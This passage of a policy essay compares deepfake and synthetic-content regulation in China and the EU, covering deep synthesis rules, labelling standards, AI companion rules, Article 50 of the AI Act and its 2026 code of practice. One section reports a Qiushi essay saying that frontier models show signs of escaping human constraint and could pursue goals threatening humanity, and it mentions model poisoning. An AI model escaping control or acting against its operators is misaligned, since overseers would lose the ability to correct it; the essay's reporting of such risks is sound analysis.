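An official of the Cyberspace Administration of China explained the reasons for the rules in a published interview, *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019). The official said that China had 759 million users of online video and that deepfakes would concentrate and amplify existing risks from illegal information, including risks to political and national security. The official mentioned neither ZAO nor elections. Jing Dong, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told TechNode that China had no serious deepfake problem yet but that abuse could cause serious social and security problems. Neither gave a date, and both spoke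 only of what could happen, so their warnings are as hard to disprove as the forecast Coats had given the Senate. An employee of a video-streaming company told TechNode that scammers were succeeding without deepfakes, for instance by using fake celebrity profiles to take money from fans.

The 2020 Civil Code forbids anyone to infringe a person's rights in their likeness by forging it with information technology, and it gives the voice similar protection, the lawyer Wang Jun explained in Legal Daily's *为数字角色“建档”破解商业化监管溯源难题* (2026), an article on the commercial use of digital characters. The ban applies whether or not the fake is political or labelled. Victims have a claim against people they can identify, but the practice continues. In March 2026 more than twenty voice actors from one dubbing company publicly protested against AI copies of their voices. Legal Daily also found AI-made dramas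 that blended film stars' faces into their characters without permission.

### How the rules reached chatbots

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for technology that uses algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Regulators published draft rules on it in January 2022, which DigiChina translated as *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). They signed the final version on 25 November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 23 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) covers "question-and-answer dialogues" as well as face swapping and voice conversion.

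OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the signing, so China had a chatbot rule before most people had used a chatbot like it. By April 2023, the law firm Arnold & Porter was telling clients, in *What to Know About China's New AI Regulations* (2023), that the provisions already governed generative AI. The drafters didn't need to predict ChatGPT. Programs that wrote passable text, such as GPT-2, had existed since 2019, and a definition broad enough to include them also included their successors.

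The 2019 rules targeted platforms and their users. The deep synthesis provisions added companies that run the generating tools and the "technical supporters" that supply them with technology. A tool's provider must check what users enter and what the tool produces. It must put a prominent label on output that could mislead the public, such as a cloned voice, a swapped face or text from a program that imitates a person. It must also attach a mark that doesn't interfere with the file's use, and nobody may remove the label or the mark. App stores must check that deep synthesis apps have completed their security assessments and filings.

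Before someone edits another person's face or voice, the provider must prompt them to notify that person and get consent. The provider doesn't have to check that they did so. This is a weak protection against a user who intends harm, who can dismiss the prompt.

The provisions also require companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file with the regulators. This duty came from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022), which cover the algorithms that choose what people see online. Article 19 refers to those regulations in a fuller translation of the provisions, the agency's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022).

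The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued in July, apply to services offered to the public. They require providers to respect people's rights in their likeness and to take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable. The law firm Conventus Law counted them as the third Chinese regulation devoted to a particular AI technology, after those on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, and noted that the final version relaxed some of the draft's requirements.

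The measures simply refer to the deep synthesis provisions for labelling, according to the text in the legal database CYRILLA. A platform can delete a video, but a chatbot may produce the same sentence again for the next user, so the duty to remove content had to change. Providers that discover illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem by further training the model and report the case.

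### Labels in 2025 and companions in 2026

The 2019 rules required a prominent label but did not describe it. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, specify where a label goes in each medium. For example, a video needs one at the start and near the picture, and an audio file can carry a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a national standard, took effect the same day.

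Every generated file must also carry hidden metadata that name the provider and give the content a reference number. Platforms check these metadata when someone uploads a file. If they show that AI made the file, the platform labels it as synthetic. If they are missing but the uploader declares AI use, the label says that the file may be synthetic. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of generation, it labels the file as suspected synthetic content. These labels may not survive copying, and viewers may not notice them.

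The measures are looser than the 2019 rules in one respect. Under Article 9, a user may ask for output without a visible label. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling, but must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. Someone planning a fraud could make this request, but the record would link the file to a verified identity.

In 2026 regulators turned to a harm that does not involve deceiving third parties. Rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July, cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" but not customer service or work assistants, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Providers must remind users after more than two hours of continuous use and step in when someone shows extreme distress. They must also meet the existing labelling duty and tell users that they are talking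 to an AI, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). The rules also keep the older political bans. 郭's report *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) lists subversive content first among the things a companion may not generate, and emotional manipulation among the last.

A separate draft on "digital virtual humans" came out in April 2026 and was still a draft in August. It would forbid building a digital character from a real person's face or voice without consent, according to the law professor Chen Bing (陈, 2026, *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*).

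The table follows each duty from 2019. The new rules did not replace the old ones, so a duty missing from a later text can still bind a company under an earlier one.

| Duty | In the 2019 rules | In later rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real names | No publishing without a verified identity | Same duty for deep synthesis; since 2025, records of who received unlabelled output | Kept |
| Visible labels | Synthetic audio and video | Text, images and virtual scenes as well; chatbots and companions included | Widened, with an exception on request since 2025 |
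| Hidden marks | None | Marks since 2023; data naming the provider since 2025 | Added |
| Fake-news ban | Audio and video made with deep learning | All deep synthesis, text included | Widened |
| Detection and removal | Platforms search, delete and report, and hold back unlabelled files | Tool providers check inputs and outputs, and retrain models; platforms add missing labels themselves | Widened, but gentler on unlabelled files |
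| Rumour rebuttal | Platforms | Deep synthesis providers too, but no mention in the 2025 measures | Kept, then not extended |
| Security assessment | New features that could mobilise people | Tools that generate faces or voices, and AI companions; companies must also file their algorithms | Widened |
| Likeness | Ban on content that infringes it | Civil Code clause in 2020; consent prompt since 2023 | Strengthened |

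### Did the narrow rules prepare the general ones?

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, has argued that they did. In his view, regulators who start by regulating one technology at a time gain reusable tools, such as a register of algorithms, and officials who know how to use them. When general-purpose models arrive, they adapt what they have.

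The cross-references in the Chinese texts support the part about tools. The 2023 and 2025 measures both take their labeling requirements from the deep synthesis provisions, and the companion rules rely on those requirements and on algorithm filing. Regulators also moved quickly, finishing the generative AI measures less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared. The part about expertise is harder to confirm, because a rule doesn't show what the people who enforce it have learned. Better evidence would be a security assessment that found a serious fault, or a record of the same officials working on one rule after another.

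The rival explanation is that a state that already censored the internet would have written much the same rules for chatbots even if it had never regulated deepfakes. Good evidence supports this too. CECC's *New Internet Regulations Tighten State Control Over Audio and Video*, published by a US government commission that monitors human rights in China, describes older rules that already banned politically sensitive audio and video and required companies to delete and report it. A serious violation could bar a company's managers from the business for five years. The commission traced similar requirements back to 2000. Article 1 of the 2019 rules names several of these older regulations as their legal basis, and the real-name duty comes from the Cybersecurity Law.

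So the two explanations fit different duties. Censorship explains the rules on forbidden content, deletion, reports to regulators and real names, but not the requirement to seek consent before editing someone's face. Labels partly fit both explanations, since they warn viewers but their hidden data also help officials find out which company's tool made a file.

In December 2019, a month after the video rules, regulators issued general rules on all online content, which Hao (2019) translated as *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*. If regulators had only wanted to control content, they could have amended those rules to mention chatbots. They wrote separate rules for AI instead, which is modest evidence for Sheehan's view.

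Even so, the deepfake rules were only one source of the generative AI rules. They mainly contributed the labels and a definition broad enough to include chatbots, while algorithm filing came from the rules on recommendation feeds. These narrow rules probably made the later ones quicker to write and more technical, but most of the duties to suppress content would have existed anyway. A government that copied the narrow rules without China's older system of control should therefore expect less from them.

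On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the announcement, noted that China still had no national AI law. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported that the agency had already promised on 31 July to speed up the law. Wang also said the government would first review its experience of governing AI. China has had narrow AI rules for years, so this plan fits Sheehan's argument that such rules prepare the way for a general law. It won't be clear how much of that experience the law uses until its text is available.

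### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

The 2019 rules, the deep synthesis provisions and the 2025 labelling measures don't require a company to test whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or might act against its operators' instructions. They do forbid using these services to endanger national security, which lets the state punish a user who tries but doesn't specify what a developer must check before release.

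Since 2019, Chinese regulators have required security assessments mainly for services that can act like a news outlet, influence public opinion or mobilise people. The deep synthesis provisions also require them for tools that generate faces, voices or certain sensitive scenes. A model with few users but dangerous scientific skills could fall outside all of these categories. So could a powerful model that a laboratory uses only internally, since the rules apply to online services. The main criterion suits the spread of fake videos because it measures how many people a system might reach, which is a poor guide to what the system can do.

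Officials and party writers now discuss these dangers openly. At the 3 November press conference, Wang said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026 and that no country could solve the problem alone, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026).

Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further in an essay on global AI governance by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. Qing Yuan argued that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The same paragraph lists deepfakes as a present threat and mentions forged recordings of politicians that crossed borders in 2026, without identifying any.

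According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. No Chinese rule has yet followed from it. On 24 November, eight days after the essay appeared, China's market regulator said that it had worked with other countries on an international guideline for the risks of generative AI. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) gave deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models as examples of these risks.

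## The European Union: from voluntary codes to binding labels

EU law did not require anyone to label deepfakes until 2 August 2026, more than six years after China's audio and video rules took effect. Between 2018 and 2020 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, treated disinformation and artificial intelligence as separate subjects. Its disinformation policy mentioned deepfakes but relied on voluntary promises, while its AI policy was moving towards legal duties for uses such as medicine and transport.

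### What the early documents covered

The Commission set out its disinformation policy on 26 April 2018 in a Communication, a policy paper with no legal force. It warned that cheap and easy technology could now produce false pictures and recordings, or "deep fakes", which were a more powerful means of manipulating public opinion. The warning included no event or date, so it is about as hard to test as the one Coats gave the Senate nine months later.

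The paper defined disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information, made with any technology, that someone spreads for money or to deceive the public and that may cause public harm. It excluded satire and parody. The slowed Pelosi clip could have met that definition. The Commission asked platforms and advertisers to write a code of practice and reserved the option of proposing a law if the results were poor.

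Several features of EU law made a ban unattractive. Much disinformation is lawful speech, so a ban would have required officials to decide what is false. A directive from 2000 shielded hosting companies from liability for unlawful posts they didn't know about, which is weaker protection than Section 230 gives American platforms. Member states control most criminal law. Data protection law already covered some deepfakes, because a recognisable face or voice is personal data.

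Facebook, Google and Twitter signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. They promised to cut off advertising money to sites that spread disinformation, make political advertising more transparent, act against fake accounts and bots, help users judge what they read, and support researchers. None of these commitments dealt with synthetic media. A platform could have kept them all and still shown an unlabelled deepfake posted by a real person under their own name.

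An expert group appointed by the Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Its most relevant recommendation was that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and that nobody should present such a system as human. That helps someone typing to a chatbot, but a person watching a fake video isn't interacting with a machine, and the group recommended nothing specific for that case.

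The Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence followed on 19 February 2020. It proposed binding requirements for "high-risk" AI, which generally meant a risky use in a risky sector such as healthcare, transport or energy, so a face-swapping app would not have qualified. Developers of other systems could have volunteered for a label certifying that their system was trustworthy, but the label would not have shown viewers that a picture was artificial. The White Paper repeated the expert group's point about chatbots but proposed nothing on synthetic media.

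### How deepfakes became a transparency matter

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, imposed heavy duties on high-risk ones, and required only disclosure for a small remaining group, which included deepfakes, chatbots and systems that read emotions. Anyone who used AI to make a deepfake would have had to disclose it. There were exceptions for uses authorised by law to fight crime and for uses necessary for freedom of expression or of the arts. The Commission classed police software for detecting deepfakes as high-risk, which would have made the rules for detecting deepfakes heavier than the rules for making them. The European Parliament and the member states later removed this software from the high-risk list.

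The final AI Act kept deepfakes under disclosure rules but changed those rules to require makers of AI tools to mark what their systems produce, require labels on some published text, and replace the exemption for art with a lighter form of disclosure. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and these rules are in Article 50.

Treating deepfakes as a transparency matter has advantages over the bills Congress considered. Sasse's bill would have required prosecutors to prove a plan to commit a crime or a tort, whereas Article 50 applies whatever the maker intended. Legislators also avoided having to decide which fakes are harmful. But a label helps only people who might be deceived. It does little for a woman whose face someone has put into a sex video, the kind of deepfake that Ajder and colleagues found most often. The Act's drafters acknowledged part of this problem in a recital, which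 says a labelled deepfake can still be unlawful. In 2026 legislators went further and banned nudifiers.

### What Article 50 requires

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, explain the article with examples. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems and place them on the market, and on deployers, which use them professionally, though one company can be both.

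Providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty turns the expert group's 2019 recommendation into law. The European Commission extends it to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting.

Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text with a signal that software can read, and must give people a way to check for it. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost into account. Ordinary editing is exempt, as are changes that don't substantially alter the input. The guidelines also exclude source code and very short outputs.

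**Deployers must disclose deepfakes.** People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, at the latest when they first encounter the content, so deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark.

The deployer must disclose that a text is AI-generated if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that edits an AI draft in the usual way therefore needs no label.

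Article 50 also requires deployers to tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features, which has little to do with synthetic media.

The Act's definition of a "deep fake" covers more than real people. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the final guidelines extend it to things that could plausibly exist, such as a photorealistic portrait of an invented person. The "Katie Jones" profile picture would probably count, as would an advertising image that makes a product look better than it does in real life. An AI-generated sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not, because nobody would take it for a real event.

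Art and satire still need disclosure, but the deployer may choose a form that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission reads this concession strictly, so the artistic or satirical nature must be evident to the audience, and the ordinary labelling rule applies if a work is both informative and creative. A film with a digitally de-aged actor qualifies for the lighter treatment, while a teleshopping-style video with simulated customers does not. The 2019 Zuckerberg video would probably qualify as satire.

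The law-enforcement exception lets police use a deepfake without labelling it if the law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. On the same condition, they may use a chatbot without disclosing that it is AI, unless the public uses it to report crimes.

The largest gap is for private individuals, because someone using AI for a purely personal, non-professional purpose is not a deployer. The legal researcher Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, read the draft guidelines as possibly covering individuals who publicly spread deepfakes on matters of public interest. The final version exempts deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and post on social media. A private individual who fakes a candidate's confession and posts it there therefore does not have to label it under Article 50, though the tool's provider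 still has to mark the file.

Platforms that only host other people's content are not deployers either. The European Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, whereas China requires platforms to check for hidden marks and add missing labels. Very large platforms have a separate duty to reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services. The Act lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video as one way to do this, whether they were made with AI or "any other tool". That wording would cover the slowed Pelosi clip, but Article 50 does not.

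Article 50 covers foreign deployers who expect people in the EU to use their output, including those who post deepfakes on the open internet. This legally answers the objection Heck raised to Citron about creators abroad, but a regulator would still have to find the forger and collect the fine.

### The code of June 2026

Article 50 does not specify what a robust mark is, how large a label should be or where it should go. Those details are in a voluntary code that the Commission published on 10 June 2026. The Commission's AI Office started work on the code in September 2025 and appointed six independent experts to lead the process. They held three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, according to the Commission's Q&A *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

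In the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the section for providers (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is based on the premise that no single marking technique yet meets all four legal requirements. Most content that people can share online must therefore carry two marks.

One is signed metadata, information attached to the file that records whether AI generated or altered it. The provider signs and time-stamps the metadata so that later changes can be detected. The code doesn't name a standard, but IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, concluded that only C2PA, an industry format for provenance records, fits the description.

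The other is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, such as small changes to an image's pixels, meant to remain if someone removes the metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is at least 200 tokens long (roughly 150 English words). Short text gives a detector little evidence, so providers may limit access to their text detectors to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators.

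If an agency in Madrid uses an image generator to put a celebrity into an advertisement, the generator's provider attaches the signed record and embeds the watermark, and the agency adds a visible label. A viewer who doubts the label, or who finds a copy without one, can submit the image to the provider's detection tool, which must normally be free. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but never regulators, fact-checkers or researchers.

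Bontcheva and colleagues specify the capital letters "AI" for the visible label. Anyone may use a free EU icon, which comes in three variants, or design an equivalent. In a video, the label should appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, since people may join late or share a short clip. An audio deepfake should open with a short spoken disclaimer.

Forensic detection, the kind DARPA funded, is optional because the drafters judged that it was not yet mature enough to meet the legal standard. Their approach marks files at the source, as Watts recommended to Congress, but he wanted signatures mainly on authentic footage, while the EU requires marks on artificial content.

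WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, criticised the second draft on four points: privacy, the integrity of the provenance chain, models whose weights anyone can download, and public reporting. It objected that the draft addressed privacy for watermarks and logs but not for signed metadata, the most widely used way to comply. The final code discourages putting sensitive information in that metadata and recommends storing any personal details separately. The code is less strict for downloadable models than for others. Signatories must normally prohibit users from tampering with metadata, but for open-source systems they need only mention leaving it intact as good practice in the documentation, and a troll farm like the one Schiff described would ignore either instruction.

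### From adequacy to enforcement

A code of this kind gets its legal effect from an adequacy assessment. The Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did so the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026). Signing still isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but the authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the code and may count adherence in a signatory's favour when setting a fine.

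Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. The European Commission suggests that these companies compare their own measures with the code and explain any gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Even companies that refuse to sign will therefore probably have to use the code as a benchmark.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
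| 10 June 2026 | The Commission publishes the code |
| 8–9 July 2026 | The Commission and the AI Board find it adequate |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission publishes the final guidelines |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 starts to apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The grace period for marking by older systems ends |
| 2 February 2027 | Providers must make watermark detection work across systems |

Legislators added the grace period in 2026 through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. It covered only the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August. Chatbot notices and deepfake labels were required from that date. Deepfakes made earlier don't need a label, but text generated earlier does if someone publishes it after that date and no editorial exception applies.

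Breaches of Article 50 can cost up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million faces at most €60,000. The maximum fine for breaching the ban on nudifiers, which took effect on the day the grace period ended, is more than twice as high, at €35 million or 7 percent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities enforce most of Article 50, and the AI Office supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model.

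The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI, Amazon, the image generator Midjourney and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs were not on the November list. They may comply by other means, so their absence is not evidence of a breach.

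### A legal duty and a voluntary code

The EU uses the same method for general-purpose AI models, which power products such as ChatGPT. The AI Act requires providers to document these models and, for the most powerful, to assess and reduce systemic risks. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code that explains how to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

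The Code of Practice on Disinformation was an earlier test of voluntary codes, but with no legal duty behind it.

| | Disinformation, 2018 | General-purpose AI, 2025 | Synthetic content, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Platforms and advertisers | Independent experts | Independent experts |
| Legal duty behind the code | None | AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | AI Act, Article 50 |
| Notice before the duty applied | No duty | 23 days | 53 days |
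| Consequence of not signing | None | Must show compliance another way | Must show compliance another way |
| Maximum fine for breaking the duty | None | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The disinformation code had critics from the beginning. A panel of media, academic and civil-society representatives that the Commission had convened complained in 2018 that the text had no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement. In September 2020 the Commission's own assessment found that companies applied the code inconsistently, lacked shared definitions and supplied too little data for anyone to judge the results. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2021 that the code had failed to hold platforms accountable. (The auditors signed the 2026 code themselves, as a deployer.)

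A stronger version of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation followed in June 2022. It covered deepfakes for the first time, asking signatories to take account of the transparency duties in the proposed AI Act. Twitter withdrew in May 2023, which was legal because the code was voluntary. In July 2025 the EU brought the code under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits.

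The newer codes fix the most obvious fault of the earlier ones, because a company that leaves is still bound by the Act and so gains little. Meta refused to sign the general-purpose code in 2025 but must still meet every obligation that the code explains. The companies that will have to comply also no longer draft the codes, although they take part in the consultations.

The measurement problem is only partly solved. The 2026 code sets common requirements, but recognised benchmarks for marking don't exist yet, so for now a provider may rely on its own documented tests, which authorities can review. This is better than the self-assessments of 2019 because a regulator can demand the evidence and impose a fine, but the company still designs the first test of its own product. Garina also expects much to depend on how the authorities interpret compliance in practice.

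The disinformation code had no legal deadline, so experience with it did not show the problem of late delivery. Legislators settled the wording of Article 50 in 2024, but companies got the accompanying code 53 days before the duty applied and the final guidelines only 13 days before. Drafting in stages allowed the experts to use recent techniques, and the AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years. But companies that waited for the details had little time to build a marking system, which makes the grace period for older products easier to understand.

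If the Commission had found the code inadequate, it could have imposed common rules on every provider and deployer. The AI Act gives it the same power over general-purpose models. In 2018 the Commission could only threaten to propose a law, and took more than two years to propose one. By 5 December 2026 the marking duty had applied to older systems for three days, too short to tell whether the threat of fines produces better compliance than the promises of 2018 did.

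## Four views of what the episode showed

People who followed these debates have drawn at least four conclusions. Some think the early warnings were right. Others think lawmakers worried about software when the weakness lay in the institutions and channels that decide which recordings people see and trust. Scholars of online sexual abuse, and more recently a writer on fraud, object that the debates focused on politicians although other people suffered the harm. Critics of new regulation answer that most of the harmful conduct was already illegal. A person can hold more than one of these views, and Citron's work supports parts of three. Only some of the people who hold them have written about general AI systems, so any lesson for frontier AI drawn from the others is an inference.

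### The warnings were right

Chesney and Citron made the fullest early case in *Deep Fakes* (2018). They put a draft online in July 2018, almost a year before Citron testified to Congress, and the California Law Review published the article in 2019.

Chesney and Citron argued that dangerous technologies tend to reach more and more people unless they need a scarce input that somebody can control, and that control works best when the input is physical, such as plutonium. Making a deepfake takes only know-how and data. Keeping know-how secret requires both the will to do so and protection against theft, and the academics and companies that develop these methods often want to publish or sell them. Chesney and Citron therefore expected the ability to make deepfakes to spread quickly whatever anyone did to guard it. A New York Times reporter had already followed the instructions for FakeApp and,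 using 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, put his own face on Pratt's body. The result was only semi-realistic, but with an experienced helper he then made a realistic video of himself as the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel.

People pass on what they assume others have checked, they share negative and surprising news more readily, and platforms show them what their friends already like. Chesney and Citron cited a study of 126,000 stories on Twitter in which false stories were 70 percent more likely than accurate ones to be retweeted. Bots retweeted both kinds at the same rate, so they did not explain the gap.

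A correction can also come too late, as in the share-offering scenario Citron later described to Congress. Chesney and Citron called such moments "decisional chokepoints". Elections have them too, so they thought well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

Once the public knows that fakes exist, a politician can more plausibly dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Chesney and Citron called this the liar's dividend and pointed out that it grows as the public becomes better educated about fakes. Public education, which both Clark and Watts recommended to Congress, therefore has a drawback.

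The philosopher Regina Rini has described what society would lose if this continued. According to Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*, she thinks video acts as a backstop for what people say, because listeners can check a speaker's account against a recording and the risk of exposure keeps speakers more honest. If viewers stopped trusting video in general, they would have to decide whether to trust each person who filmed something. *Deepfakes and Democracy* (2025) describes the idea that deepfakes threaten democracy as widely defended. It separates two wrongs that a fake of a candidate can do, which are discrediting the candidate and taking away voters' ability to make an informed choice.

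People who now say the warnings came true often point to the price of the tools. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, from the civil society alliance CIVICUS, describes tools for making hyperrealistic deepfakes as available to the public for the first time at virtually no cost. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that even the word "deepfakes" is now too narrow. Ferrara is concerned about "synthetic realities", whole AI-generated information environments that respond to the user and can be tailored to one person.

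On this view, a wrong date matters little. Schiff's forecasts for November 2020 could at best be said to have come true late, but Chesney and Citron mostly gave no dates and argued only that harm would follow as the tools spread. Their defenders can fairly add that an early warning leaves time to prepare. But legislators can't tell from an undated warning when to act or which tools to expect.

Chesney and Citron opposed a ban because they thought it would threaten satire and invite politically selective prosecutions. They wanted platforms to earn their immunity, as Citron later told Congress, but suggested safeguards such as an expiry date for the new rule, caps on damages, and a requirement that victims notify the platform before suing. They also wanted the president to declare a national emergency over foreign disinformation, so that the government could impose sanctions without showing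 that any hacking took place. They predicted that companies would sell "immutable life logs", continuous records of a customer's movements that could serve as an alibi, but urged caution about these logs because of the loss of privacy.

Neither author applied the argument to general AI systems, but its implications for them are fairly clear. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which are scarce physical goods, so by this reasoning governments could slow the spread of the ability to train one. But a trained model is a file, and once its developer publishes it or a thief copies it, it can spread as the face-swapping code did. The argument therefore favours controls before release and suggests that controls afterwards are unlikely to work. Clark came closest to drawing a general lesson at the time, in his written statement to Congress.

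### The weakness lay in institutions and distribution

Chesney and Citron opened their article with a fake that also supports a rival view. In March 2018, somebody altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting who had torn up a shooting target for a Teen Vogue video, to show her tearing up the US Constitution. Chesney and Citron don't mention AI when they describe the fake. They list three things that limited the damage: the original was easy to find, journalists were paying attention and debunked the fake, and the fake was crude. Only the last is about technology, and many people believed the picture anyway.

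Paris and Donovan make the same point more generally in their work on cheapfakes. If crude fakes already work, much of their effect must come from how platforms distribute them and what viewers are ready to believe. The marginal risk of deepfakes, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could do without AI, may then be smaller than forecasters assumed.

Chesney and Citron noted that people have doctored photographs since photography began. In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) replies to Rini that the direst predictions rest on a mistaken idea of how people learn from recordings. Viewers rely not only on the camera but also on social norms about who makes recordings, who publishes them and what happens to those who cheat. Habgood-Coote calls the debate's mistake "technochauvinism", the assumption that the best solution to a problem is a technical one. If norms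 kept photographs useful as evidence despite a long history of fakery, repairing those norms should help more than building a better detector.

In *Pyrite or Panic?*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Wilde (2025) accepts that machine learning has made fakes easier to produce and harder to tell from genuine recordings. He disagrees about the remedy, and recommends improving institutional backstops instead of digital ones. In a podcast, *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), he discussed the long history of audiovisual fakery, the 2024 elections, and how law and policy could rely less on technology.

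Courts are the clearest example of such a backstop. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* describes a justice system that has long dealt with forgeries and where attempts to claim the liar's dividend have failed. Governments and politicians from Myanmar to Spain have disputed damaging recordings in public. Unlike social media users, a court can question the person who made a recording and penalise a lawyer who lies about it.

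The same reasoning applies to labels and provenance records. The Tech Policy Press article *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues that a certificate of authenticity is worthless to someone who distrusts its issuer or no longer cares whether a recording is real. It also describes the institutions people would need to trust as eroding, so this remedy may be as hard to carry out as the technical ones.

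Others put the weakness in distribution. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes a forger who needs three things: public pictures of the target, ordinary software, and a platform with a large audience. Generating a fake takes fewer resources than authenticating a recording thoroughly, and recommendation algorithms multiply the harm. The paper therefore recommends managing the whole chain from creation to incident response, with detection as only one part. This is a moderate version of the view, since it still treats the tools as part of the problem.

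*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with people who deal with AI-made political content, argues that a focus on deception obscures how people use generative AI in politics. If supporters openly share AI-made images that nobody takes for photographs, detecting them reveals nothing new.

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at the think tank The Future of Free Speech, adds that alarm about deepfakes also does harm. Before the 2024 elections, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb, and major newspapers printed similar warnings. Calvet-Bademunt cites studies that found AI had little effect on the results, and research linking news consumption to greater worry about AI in elections. In this view, frightened legislators restrict political speech to prevent a harm that mostly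 failed to appear. Calvet-Bademunt would avoid outright bans on political deepfakes and promote AI literacy, transparency and researchers' access to data.

Calvet-Bademunt, who holds this view, draws the wider lesson directly, warning the officials who enforce the EU AI Act, American state legislators and the drafters of a federal AI plan against forcing models to conform to "specific and arbitrary values". That advice concerns what models may say, so it doesn't settle what to do about a model that could help someone build a weapon.

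The lesson inferred from Wilde and Habgood-Coote would be to strengthen the defenses between a misused model and its victims, such as the companies that screen orders for dangerous DNA or the teams that repair insecure software. The inference is weaker for biological and software attacks than for political fakes, because a political fake usually works only if somebody believes it, while a virus can do harm whatever people believe.

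### The debate looked at the wrong victims

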